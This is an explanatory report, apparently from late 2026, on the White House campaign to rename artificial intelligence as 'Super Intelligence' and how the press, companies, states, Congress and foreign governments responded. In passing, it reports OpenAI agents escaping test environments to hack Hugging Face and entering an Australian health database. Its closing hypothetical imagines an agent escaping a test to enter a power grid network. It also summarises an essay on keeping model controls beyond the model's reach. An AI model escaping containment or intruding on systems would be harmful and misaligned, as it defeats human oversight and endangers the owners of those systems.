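Some officials tried to change reporters' vocabulary in person. The first known case came on 24 September, when Sebastian Gorka, the senior director for counterterrorism at the National Security Council, wagged his finger at a Newsmax presenter who had said "AI". Raw Story's *'So pathetic'* (2026) reports that people online mocked him for it. The order did not yet exist, and Trump's speech two days earlier had promised a change only in government documents.

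In November a reporter asked the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI had caused a nationwide halt to flights. *Trump’s Bizarre Renaming Crusade Hits Humiliating Snag* (Kimmins, 2026) reports that he replied, "We call it SI around here, remember?" The order governs the wording of his department's own communications but not a reporter's question, so "we" was accurate if he meant the department.

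### The Wall Street Journal and the promised ban

On Tuesday 27 October, nineteen days after the post, Trump asked on Truth Social when The Wall Street Journal would start using "SI (Super Intelligence)" in place of "Artificial Intelligence (AI)", which he called "a very bad and inaccurate name". He said virtually everyone else was using the new name or soon would be, and promised that "we" would soon ban the old term in "all relevant documents, and everything else".

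The first of the two sentences is about the Journal, a private newspaper whose vocabulary Trump has no authority over, and the second is about a ban by an unspecified "we". The September order binds only federal agencies, and the White House did not claim a wider reach in its statement to Newsweek that day. But a reader could easily suppose that the ban would cover the Journal, because Trump put the two sentences together and added "everything else".

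Neither Silverman's account nor Rosciglione (2026), *Trump Declares War on Two Words in Bizarre Spat With Murdoch Paper*, which the Daily Beast published that afternoon, includes any reply from the Journal. Rosciglione reports that the Journal was still using the established name. It probably still was a month later, since on 28 November Trump accused both the Journal and Fox News of going out of their way to say "AI".

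Trump does not appear to have banned the term by 6 December, but Townhall, like Silverman, wrote as if he had. Townhall's summary of Charles's article began "Donald Trump bans the term". Rosciglione was more careful, writing that Trump "said he will be banning" it.

Silverman compared the episode with a dispute from 2017, when reporters learned that officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been advised to avoid seven terms in budget documents, including "fetus", "transgender" and "science-based". Federal health officials disputed that this amounted to a ban, and the agency's director said, "There are no banned words at CDC." In 2026, by contrast, the president himself announced a ban, while his spokesperson described something closer to a naming policy.

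### Fox News

Trump complained about Shannon Bream, who presents *Fox News Sunday*, over a programme about the technology. "She says, 'Artificial,' over and over again," he wrote on 28 November, and asked whether someone could explain the correct name to her. After promising the SEC mandate, he added, "Like me, he likes ACCURACY in language!" In *Trump Furious That Nobody Is Calling AI by His Dingbat New Name*, Tangermann (2026) quotes the message and argues that the name had failed to catch on even among Fox's presenters.

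The next morning Bream devoted a special hour to the "State of AI". Raw Story's *Fox News' Shannon Bream spectacularly defies Trump 'at the top'* (2026) reports that the phrase ran across the on-screen graphics. The graphics are better evidence of the programme's own choice than anything Bream said, because a presenter may use a familiar word without thinking, but somebody has to design a title. The producers had probably chosen the title before Trump complained, but they kept it when they could have changed the caption overnight.

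Bream also told Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, that "the questions are still the same" whichever name people used, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by the journalism institute Poynter. She was declining to argue about the name, which is milder than the defiance several headlines described. *Trump targets Fox’s Shannon Bream over AI terminology* (2026), in the trade magazine Editor and Publisher, says only that she "continued using" the old term.

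Bream's colleagues at Fox were more combative. Brit Hume, the network's chief political analyst, replied to Trump that no government agency can make a name mandatory. Jessica Tarlov and Leslie Marshall also cheered Bream on (Latchem, 2026, *Fox Colleagues Rally Behind Anchor Who Snubbed Trump on Air*), though their support is less surprising than Hume's because they are two of the network's liberal commentators. All three were speaking for themselves, so their remarks don't establish what Fox tells its staff to write.

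### Counts of who says "SI"

The best numbers on usage come from a Washington Post analysis published on 3 December, which Kimmins and EconoTimes both summarise. It found that about 8% of Republican politicians' social media posts about the technology used "super intelligence". Kimmins adds that almost all of the politicians had used "Gulf of America" after Trump renamed the Gulf of Mexico.

Neither summary gives the sample size, so the figure's precision is unclear. If the Post drew 120 posts at random, the true share could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%; with 1,200 posts, the range would be about 7% to 10%. Either way, the politicians with the most reason to please Trump chose the new name in only a small minority of posts. A single post can also contain both names, which complicates the count. In November the FBI director, Kash Patel, wrote about an "AI working group" and the bureau's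 growing use of "super intelligence" in the same message. He explained that "AI" was part of the group's original name.

The contrast with the gulf is probably due in part to how often each subject comes up. Most politicians seldom need to mention the Gulf of Mexico, and those who write "Gulf of America" often do so to make a point. Politicians mention AI routinely, when they discuss data centres, jobs or a bill whose text says "artificial intelligence", and they want voters to understand them.

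The Post also counted the terms in speech and found that Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, said "SI" about 25 times across several panel discussions, while the other participants said "AI" 141 times. EconoTimes reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "AI" 17 times and never said "SI" in appearances before congressional committees on 1 December. Huang had earlier likened the phrase "artificial intelligence" to calling a car a "fake horse", so he seems to share Trump's objection to the name even though he still uses its abbreviation.

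As of early December, these figures contradict Trump's October claim that virtually everyone else was using the new name or soon would be. They cover politicians and public speakers but not newspapers. Simply counting "super intelligence" in news stories would overstate its adoption, because every article about the renaming contains the phrase, including those that ridicule it. Search figures have the same weakness, since someone who searched Google for the phrase on 8 October may only have wanted to know why Trump was angry.

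### Can a government impose a name?

Linehan argued in The Irish Times on 24 November that "fashionable theories and rebranding campaigns" always lose to the way people choose to speak. The history of North America's highest mountain supports his claim. Federal law named it Mount McKinley in 1917, but many Alaskans kept calling it Denali. Alaska officially adopted Denali in 1975, and the federal government did the same in 2015. Trump restored McKinley as the federal name in January 2025.

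"SI" also has practical disadvantages, because it replaces an abbreviation almost everybody knows with one that already has other meanings. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, one of the first agencies to promise to use the new name, also publishes the official American guides to the International System of Units, which scientists everywhere call the SI.

There is a reasonable case that the government's wording could spread, because governments write many documents and people who depend on those documents tend to copy their vocabulary. For example, a company that copies "SI" into a bid for a federal contract may then reuse the description in its sales brochures. Similarly, Google Maps began showing "Gulf of America" to users in the United States in February 2025 because Google takes American place names from a federal database, so the change didn't depend on persuading users.

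This approach does not always work even for places. Trump proposed in August 2026 to call Lake Ontario "Lake America" and later talked of renaming the Atlantic. 张 notes that Google's chief executive reportedly refused to change the maps to match. A federal court also struck down the addition of Trump's name to the Kennedy Center in Washington.

Official names are most likely to catch on when a recognised authority chooses them or when the thing has no other name. Americans say "Social Security" because Congress used the phrase in 1935 for a new programme. In January 2025 the AP accepted "Mount McKinley" because the mountain lies wholly inside the United States, where the president can change federal place names, but it kept "Gulf of Mexico" for a body of water that other countries share. No authority decides what English speakers call a kind of software, and this kind has been called "artificial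 intelligence" for seventy-one years.

Linehan's "always" is therefore too strong as a general rule, but he is probably right about this case. The new name could still last for years in the titles of offices and programmes while journalists keep using the old one for the technology. In Newsweek on 6 December, Giella used both names in one sentence, writing that the Super Intelligence Task Force had announced guidance on "AI compliance".

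## How did AI companies respond?

Salesforce renamed a product the day after the post, and a day later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published an essay that used only the new name. Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos had endorsed the name before Trump made the "enemy" statement. But executives at several of the biggest companies, including Microsoft, kept saying "AI" in public that autumn.

### The lunch and the accord

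On 29 September Trump hosted a lunch on super intelligence in the East Room of the White House. *Bend the Knee* (Strange, 2026) lists some of the guests: Musk, Bezos, Nadella, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir. Afterwards Trump backed industry self-regulation, according to *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI* (Stanciuc, 2026).

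Executives Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that day. Nadella and Bezos did not sign, although Microsoft and Amazon also develop large models.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the signers agreed to four layers of oversight, which appear to be internal controls, internal audits, external audits and scrutiny by the company's board. Listed companies check their accounts similarly. For AI, a control might be a rule that nobody releases a model before certain tests. An internal auditor would check that staff followed the rule, an outside auditor would check the company's own work, and the directors would have to deal with what the auditors found. *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order* (Constantin, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary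 pledge for companies that build frontier models, meaning the most capable ones.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", implying that it is not legally binding. A company that skipped an audit would break a promise to the president but probably would not break any law. The promise could still have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's false public assurances to consumers as deception. Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering turning the framework into binding regulation.

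The accord has the new name in its title, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises its commitments as internal controls, audits and board oversight, with no promise about vocabulary.

### Did the executives sign the order?

The six executives signed only the accord. Stanciuc mistook two pages that Trump posted on Truth Social for part of the order. The second page carried the executives' signatures as well as Trump's. The mistake was easy to make because the pages bore the order's title, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence".

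An executive order needs only the president's signature. Open Magazine connects the accord with Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, the same six companies that employ the people on Trump's second page. The Next Web published Stanciuc's version and, five days later, an article in which Constantin writes that Musk was one of six technology leaders who signed the accord.

Signing the order would have meant endorsing the replacement of "artificial intelligence", whereas the executives who signed the accord promised audits, in a document whose title the White House had presumably chosen.

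### Musk and Bezos, before the post

On the morning of Sunday 4 October, four days before the post, Musk wrote that there would be no more AI and that SI was better, Constantin reports. Later that day, a user on X got a reply from him after asking whether SpaceXAI, his rocket company's artificial intelligence unit, could become SpaceXSI. "Yes, we will make that change," Musk wrote. He gave no date, and the unit's X account still used the old name when Reuters reported his reply.

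SpaceXSI would be the unit's third name in 2026. SpaceX bought xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, in February and renamed it SpaceXAI on 6 July. That name was three months old when Musk agreed to drop it.

Bezos praised "SI" on Fox News on 7 October, the day before the post. He founded Amazon but no longer runs it (Siegler, *SIgh*, 2026), so his remark does not commit the company to anything.

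Salon published an article about technology leaders embracing the new name on the evening of 8 October. Its headline paired their embrace with Trump's attack, but Musk and Bezos had both spoken before he made what may have been a threat. They were responding to the renaming, so their remarks can't show how companies reacted to being called the enemy.

### Salesforce and Microsoft, after the post

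The clearest change came on Friday 9 October, when Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, wrote on X: "The era of Super Intelligence is here. AIForce is officially SIForce." *Salesforce renames AIForce to SIForce after Trump's push* (Stan, 2026) reports that this renamed the company's platform for AI agents, not the company itself. *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (The News International, 2026) notes that nobody had ordered Salesforce to make the change.

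AIForce was even newer than SpaceXAI. *Salesforce Dreamforce 2026* (Millward, 2026) reports that Benioff presented it on 15 September at Dreamforce, the company's annual conference, as an interface that connects a customer's data and workflows to AI tools. He renamed it 24 days later. Salesforce was also trying to persuade investors that AI would not make its older products obsolete, so it had a reason to want the most impressive label available.

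The timing suggests that the post prompted the change, but Benioff's phrase "the era of Super Intelligence" comes from the order's title, which suggests he was responding to the order. He may have chosen the name before 8 October and announced it afterwards. Musk had promised a similar change five days earlier without mentioning enemies, so the order alone was evidently enough to persuade some executives.

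Nadella followed on 10 October with a blog post, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026). Including the title, he used "Super Intelligence" four times and "SI" once, but never "AI". When he started the blog in December 2025, he wrote about AI under its usual name.

In the essay, Nadella argues that nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or settings inside it, yet companies give these systems access to their most sensitive information. He recommends treating a model like an employee who might make a mistake or fall under an outsider's control. He says companies should limit what the model can access, log what it does, and keep the controls outside it so that it cannot tamper with them. He concludes that the most trustworthy system will be the one that lets people "trust the model the least". Siegler calls the proposal self-serving because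 Microsoft would be happy to provide the protection.

He was using the name in Trump's sense, since he refers to "today's Super Intelligence systems", which are not superintelligent in the older sense.

Reed Albergotti asked Nadella about the renaming in an interview that Semafor published on 21 October. *Microsoft CEO defends ‘superintelligence’ term, warns of AI security risks* (Quasim, 2026) quotes him as telling Albergotti to take it up with the president: "He named it." Nadella added that it was "as good a name as anything as far as I'm concerned". He gave no argument for the term and didn't say that it was more accurate, although the headline calls his response a defence. He seems to have no strong opinion about the name and no wish to quarrel over it.

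The available evidence shows the change only in one man's essay. Microsoft as a whole did not switch, and its executives said "AI" on its third-quarter earnings call, which came after the essay.

### Nvidia, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic

Commentators expected Nvidia to go furthest with the rebranding. On 1 October Lawler named it among the companies leading the effort with Trump, and ten days later Siegler wrote that nobody seemed "more bought in" than Huang, who might never say "AI" in public again before Trump left office. But Huang kept to "AI" before congressional committees on 1 December. He may have been influenced by speaking to lawmakers whose statutes use the old term, though the appearance was also an obvious chance to please the White House.

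Amazon executives and executives at Alphabet, Google's parent company, also kept to "AI" on their third-quarter earnings calls. These calls are better evidence of ordinary usage than a chief executive's post on X, because the executives discussed their business at length and answered questions.

Companies also have practical reasons to keep the old term when they talk to shareholders. A new label makes it harder for investors to compare one quarter with the last, and an inflated one can cause legal trouble. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false claims about their use of AI. A company that described its customer-service chatbot to investors as "super intelligence" would be wise to state that it was using the government's definition.

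The renaming is a problem for OpenAI in a way it isn't for Google and Amazon, because the old abbreviation is part of OpenAI's name. Business Insider asked OpenAI and Scale AI, which supplies training data, about the change. Stan reports that neither responded. The News International writes that both "declined to comment", as did Character AI and Resolve AI. Declining is a little more deliberate than not replying, but we can't infer from either what a company thinks of the new name. A press office may have ignored the question because it had nothing to announce.

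There appears to be no count of the terms OpenAI and Anthropic have used since 8 October. Brockman and Amodei signed the accord, which has "Super Intelligence" in its title, but that doesn't show what term either man uses at work.

### Companies that already said "superintelligence"

Some companies used the one-word term "superintelligence" before Trump renamed existing AI, so they can look like converts to his name. The most obvious case is Zuckerberg, whose company set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025. The next month, more than a year before Trump's renaming, he published a letter on "personal superintelligence", a future technology that he described as coming into sight. Open Magazine reports that at the White House he spoke about the layers of auditing and the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. If he says "superintelligence" in an interview, he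 is most likely continuing an old habit.

OpenAI used the word even earlier. In May 2023 Brockman, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever published a short essay on the governance of superintelligence, which they defined as future systems dramatically more capable than even human-level AI. They proposed an international authority that could inspect the most powerful projects and require audits. The accord Brockman signed three years later also provides for audits, but without such an authority. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, a company also named after a technology that did not yet exist.

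Microsoft now uses "superintelligence" in two senses. Fortune (2025) reported in November 2025 on a new superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, Microsoft AI. Suleyman told the magazine that building a "humanist" superintelligence would always require caution about capabilities that were not ready. Microsoft AI writes in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that it wants to secure almost all "the benefits of AI" while avoiding the most extreme risks. It uses "AI" for the technology in general and "superintelligence" for what it hopes to build. Nadella's essay uses "superintelligence" for the technology in general, so a customer who reads both could reasonably conclude that Microsoft has already built what Suleyman's team is working toward.

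Searching company announcements for "superintelligence" would exaggerate Trump's influence. A stricter test is whether a company uses the term for products it already sells, as Salesforce and Nadella do. Musk is harder to classify because he has called SpaceX a superintelligence company, which could describe its products or its ambitions.

### WIRED's charge of meekness

WIRED criticised the industry's leaders within days of the order. According to Newsroom America's summary of 2 October, the magazine wrote that billionaires who had talked obsessively about AI for years had "meekly" gone along with the change, and that their silence let Trump claim they had actively blessed his idea. Trump said something close to this on the day of the signing, claiming that everyone agreed the technology was not artificial.

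Accounts differ on whether the executives watched Trump sign the order. According to a summary of WIRED's report, he signed it at the lunch. Stanciuc's report, published at 4:53 pm Washington time, still described the renaming as a plan, and Compton's page places the order after the meeting. If the guests had already left, they had less opportunity to object than WIRED's account implies, though any of them could have objected the next day.

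Musk and Bezos were silent at first, but both praised the name within a week. Some other guests have still said nothing publicly about it. Their silence is poor evidence of their views, since they may have agreed with Trump, been afraid of him, or cared only about the audits.

The executives could reply that the name does them little harm. On the day of the lunch Trump endorsed self-regulation, which matters far more to an AI company than what federal web pages call its products. An executive who hopes to influence the president on regulation might sensibly avoid arguing with him about vocabulary. This is a good defence of saying nothing but a weaker defence of adopting the name, because confusion between existing systems and far more powerful ones mostly harms other people, such as the voters and lawmakers who have to tell them apart.

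Some executives also seem to like the new name, or at least to dislike the old one. Bezos said so, and Huang's "fake horse" remark suggests the same. People who sell AI products benefit from a more flattering term, so their preference is self-interested, but that does not make it insincere. WIRED's word "meekly" does not fit executives who wanted the change.

Siegler, responding to both the post and the order, calls the term a "litmus test of fealty". He argues that the executives have little choice, because a president who is angry with them can hurt their companies and shareholders. Chief executives' duty is to those shareholders, and it doesn't require them to use the word "artificial". But he largely accepts WIRED's account of what happened and disputes only whether the executives deserve blame for it.

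Siegler's main example is Tim Cook, who had cultivated Trump for years as Apple's chief executive. He writes that Cook fell out of favour after declining to join one presidential trip abroad, and later gave Trump a golden gift in the Oval Office. But when Trump complained in May 2025 of "a little problem with Tim Cook", the reason he gave was Apple's plan to make iPhones in India. Within days he threatened a tariff of at least 25% on iPhones made abroad. The episode shows that displeasing Trump can be expensive for a company, but Cook had displeased him over factories and perhaps a trip, which matter much more than a choice of words.

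## How did states, Congress and other governments respond?

California told its agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence", and members of Congress kept proposing bills about "AI". Russia publicly objected to the renaming, while China, France and Britain kept discussing "artificial intelligence". Nearly all of this was a response to Trump's UN speech or to the order. No state or foreign government appears to have responded to the 8 October post.

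### California and the other states

Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat and frequent opponent of Trump, signed Executive Order N-10-26 on 30 September, the day after the federal order and eight days before Trump's post. In the passage Giella quotes, the order directs state agencies to keep the established name "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government".

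She writes that Newsom's order directly contradicts Trump's. The two orders give opposite instructions, but they don't conflict in law because each governs only the staff of the government that issued it. For example, a federal highway official who writes "SI" and a California highway official who writes "AI" are each following their own government's order.

Trump could not have extended his order to California's agencies. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal requirement that local sheriffs run background checks on handgun buyers, ruling that the federal government may not make state and local officials carry out its programmes. A president would have an even weaker claim to dictate the wording of a state website.

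Federal money would give Washington more leverage. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress withhold some highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, but said such conditions must be clear and related to the purpose of the spending. A grant programme could probably require a state to write "SI" in reports it funds. Withholding highway money because a state's health department uses "AI" would be much harder to defend, and Congress would normally have to authorise the condition.

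Newsom's order changed little in practice, since California's agencies already used the old term. It mainly settles what they should do when federal paperwork uses the new one. Seven weeks later, his office was still using "AI" in the headline of an 18 November press release, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). He leaves office in January 2027, and his successor could revoke the order.

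No other state appears to have issued an order on either side. A Republican governor who wanted to please Trump by adopting "SI" would face the same difficulty as the federal government, because state laws also use the old term. Republican-controlled legislatures passed Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act in 2024 and Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act in 2025. Both titles predate the renaming, so they don't show lawmakers' views of the new name, but agencies in those states would still have to use the old one when citing the laws.

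### Bills in Congress

On 1 December Ted Lieu guaranteed that Congress would not call artificial intelligence "SI" from next year, except for models at or near superintelligence. Trump's order doesn't apply to Congress, though Giella presents Lieu's statement as a prediction that Congress won't comply with it.

Lieu's guarantee carries more weight than most members' would because he can influence how his party's members describe the technology. He is the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026). He has no such influence over Republicans, and the Senate writes its own bills.

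Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two months before the renaming. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off. Lieu's co-sponsor is Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. In late November Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill before the new Congress takes over. If it passes, Trump will have to decide whether to sign a bill with "AI" in its name about three months after telling his agencies to stop writing the abbreviation.

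Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a more drastic bill the day after Trump's UN speech. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that it would ban artificial superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes what would be banned as "one type of AI". The proposed department would also be awkward for Trump, because it would belong to the executive branch, where the order applies, but he could not change a name that Congress had set by statute.

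Three other proposals for regulating the most capable models were before Congress in early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, an AI policy publication. The proposals, none of which is law, are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

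Lawmakers who want to single out the strongest systems usually call them "frontier" models, a term that doesn't require them to say how intelligent the models are. A frontier model of 2026 may look ordinary in 2029, but by then the term will apply to newer models. A law that called today's models "super intelligence" would need a definition explaining why they still qualified years later. Lieu would face this problem too, because he would allow "SI" for models that only come close to superintelligence.

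No Republican bill to write "Super Intelligence" into federal law has attracted notice. Republicans moved faster on the Gulf of Mexico, with the House voting 211 to 206 in May 2025 to make "Gulf of America" the legal name, less than four months after Trump renamed it. They may be waiting for the legislative language that Trump asked Michael Kratsios to draft, but they also seldom use "Super Intelligence" on social media, which doesn't require a draft from the White House.

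### Why Trump cannot change the word in a statute

The president can propose new wording for a federal statute, but changing a word in it requires another statute. Both houses of Congress must pass that statute in identical form, and the president must sign it or Congress must pass it again by two-thirds majorities over his veto. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the president cancel individual items of spending and tax relief after signing a bill, because this amounted to amending a statute alone. If the president replaced "artificial" with "super" on his own, he would also be amending a statute, though in a smaller way.

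Congress has replaced a term across many laws before. In 2010 it passed Rosa's Law, named after a girl with Down syndrome, which replaced "mental retardation" with "intellectual disability" in a list of federal health, education and labour statutes. The drafters amended the provisions one by one and specified that the new wording was not meant to change who was covered or what anyone was entitled to, and that states did not have to change the terminology in their own laws.

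A "Super Intelligence" act could copy Rosa's Law, including its provision on states, which would leave California free to go on as before. But Rosa's Law replaced a term that many of the people it described found insulting and that both parties wanted to remove. There is no comparable agreement that the term "artificial intelligence" does harm.

### The Security Council meeting

American officials first used the new name in a diplomatic debate on 23 September, when Kratsios addressed the UN Security Council. Trump had announced it the day before and hoped the rest of the world would adopt it, as RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme'* (2026) reported. According to ABC News, the American representatives used "SI" at the meeting. The official theme was "Artificial Intelligence and International Security", according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier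 AI* (2026). The American mission could hardly avoid that phrase, which appears in full in the web address of its transcript.

France, which held the Council's presidency that month, had called the meeting. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes it as the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The meeting followed an incident in July in which agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

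Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and wanted AI to be a shared asset for all humanity, as The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports. France's foreign minister wanted countries to make common rules through the UN. Britain's foreign secretary said people could enjoy the benefits of AI only if it was regulated.

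These summaries of the French and British speeches come from 尚 and 谭 (2026), *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for Xinhua, China's state news agency. The report uses 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, for every speaker, even when it relays Kratsios's statement that the rapid progress of frontier AI is no reason to press pause. It is therefore poor evidence of the exact words that delegates used. Someone who read only this report would not know that Kratsios had called the technology anything unusual.

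The translation at least preserved Kratsios's meaning. The News International, writing in English, described the United States as calling itself the leader in "frontier superintelligence". Kratsios almost certainly meant the leading American models of 2026, but a reader who knew only the older sense of "superintelligence" would conclude that the American government had claimed to be ahead in building a machine far beyond human minds, and had then rejected international controls on it.

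Governments that disagreed about the name did not always disagree about policy. Russia's representative is reported to have said that countries should decide for themselves how to keep humans in control of AI, and that any international discussion should be between governments and by consensus. On national control, that is closer to the American position than to the French one, although Russia had no sympathy for the American name. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, avoided the issue of names by arguing that "any technology" affecting war-fighting, sovereignty and geopolitical stability was the Council's business.

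Governments had talked about the subject even more in the General Assembly, where 128 of 194 statements that session raised it. Only five delegations had done so four years earlier. The UN reported both figures under the name "artificial intelligence", but they cover the subject whatever speakers called it, so they don't show how many used the new name. They do give some idea of how many governments Trump would have to persuade.

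### What Washington and Beijing said they had agreed

Xi Jinping's visit to Washington began on the day of the Security Council meeting. Afterwards, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on the technology and a channel for incidents. Axios headlined its report *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, with the American term in quotation marks and "AI" without them. The Center on International Cooperation calls the result "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents".

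China has accepted the dialogue but apparently not the new name. This need not cause trouble while the two sides are only arranging to talk, because officials can ask each other what they mean. The American name may even help Trump at home, since he can present talks about the dangers of AI as talks about something "super".

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, and the accounts differ in substance as well as vocabulary. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, without giving details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as quoted in Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put that agreement in a written statement after the talks, according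 to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

Bessent's version covers only military decisions, while China's covers AI in general, but Bessent's is stricter because it requires a human to take part in each decision. Under China's version, a government could say that it kept AI under human control if a general merely had the power to switch a weapon off. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi had made a clearer commitment, which the White House published, that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

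Voice of America, which the US government funds, used "SI" in its headline. Under the order's definition, "military SI" includes the software armies already use to find targets and fly drones. In the older sense, it would mean a weapon controlled by a machine far more intelligent than any general, and a promise to keep humans in charge of such a weapon would constrain nobody in 2026. The American name therefore makes Bessent's claim look less important than it is.

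### Russia, the European Union and Britain

The clearest foreign objection came from Russia on 12 October, four days after the post. Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov said Moscow was concerned about the renaming, which he thought fitted Washington's strategy of strengthening its technological dominance, or winning "the AI race". He was responding to the renaming, not to the word "enemy". Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported the remark and, because Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, is a reliable guide to what the government wanted people to hear.

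He had some grounds for his interpretation, since Trump had announced the name in a speech that described a race with China. It is less clear why the name would threaten Russia. American dominance, if it lasts, will depend on chips, electricity, researchers and money, and the United States was already competing for all of these when it called the contest the AI race.

The European Union has not joined Trump's campaign, and its officials could not easily do so. Their main law on the subject is the Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024. They have to use its terms when they enforce it, and it has no rules on "super intelligence". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025. The new name, the AI Security Institute, signalled a change of priorities but kept the term "AI".

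The older name also appears in international agreements that the United States has supported. In May 2019, during Trump's first term, the United States backed the artificial intelligence principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Congress later copied the OECD's definition of the term into law almost word for word. In September 2024 the Biden administration signed a Council of Europe treaty on artificial intelligence and human rights, along with Britain and the EU. Trump can tell American diplomats to say "SI" when they discuss the treaty, but he can't change its title without the other parties' agreement.

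### An example: the duty to report an incident

Washington and Beijing could turn their incident channel into a written agreement that requires each country to tell the other within 24 hours about any serious "super intelligence" incident that might affect it. If the Chinese version used 超级智能, the term could also mean superintelligence in the older sense.

A few months later, an AI agent escapes from a test at a Chinese company and enters the network of an American power supplier. China reports nothing for three weeks. The Americans complain that China has broken the agreement, since the agent plainly falls under their definition of Super Intelligence. Chinese officials reply that 超级智能 means a machine far beyond the human mind and that nobody has built one, so they had no duty to report.

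The Americans would have a decent argument. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the two language versions would normally be equally authoritative, and an interpreter would look for the meaning that best reconciles them given the agreement's purpose. An agreement about incidents makes little sense if no existing system can cause one. But the Convention gives a term a special meaning only where the parties intended it, so the Americans would need to show that China had accepted Trump's use of the word. The United States never ratified the Convention, although it treats many of the rules as binding customary law.

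Lawyers could argue about this for months, but the power supplier needed the warning on the first day, when it could have disconnected the affected machines. Late warnings are already a problem without confusion over names. According to The News International, Australia learned of the OpenAI agent's intrusion months after it happened.

A definition clause would remove this excuse. The two governments could agree that "covered system" means a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, whatever either party calls it. The American version could then use "Super Intelligence" in its title and the Chinese version 人工智能 without changing the duty to report.

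Trump's order uses the same technique, but the statutory definition it borrows would be a poor choice here. Its phrase "human-defined objectives" might not cover an escaped agent. The OECD dealt with this in 2023 by changing its definition to cover "explicit or implicit objectives", and the EU's law uses the newer wording.

Negotiators would still have to define "incident" and "serious", which would probably take longer than choosing a name. At the Security Council, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked governments for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. An agent that reads one file it was not supposed to see might count as an incident in one country and an ordinary bug in another, even if both call it artificial intelligence.
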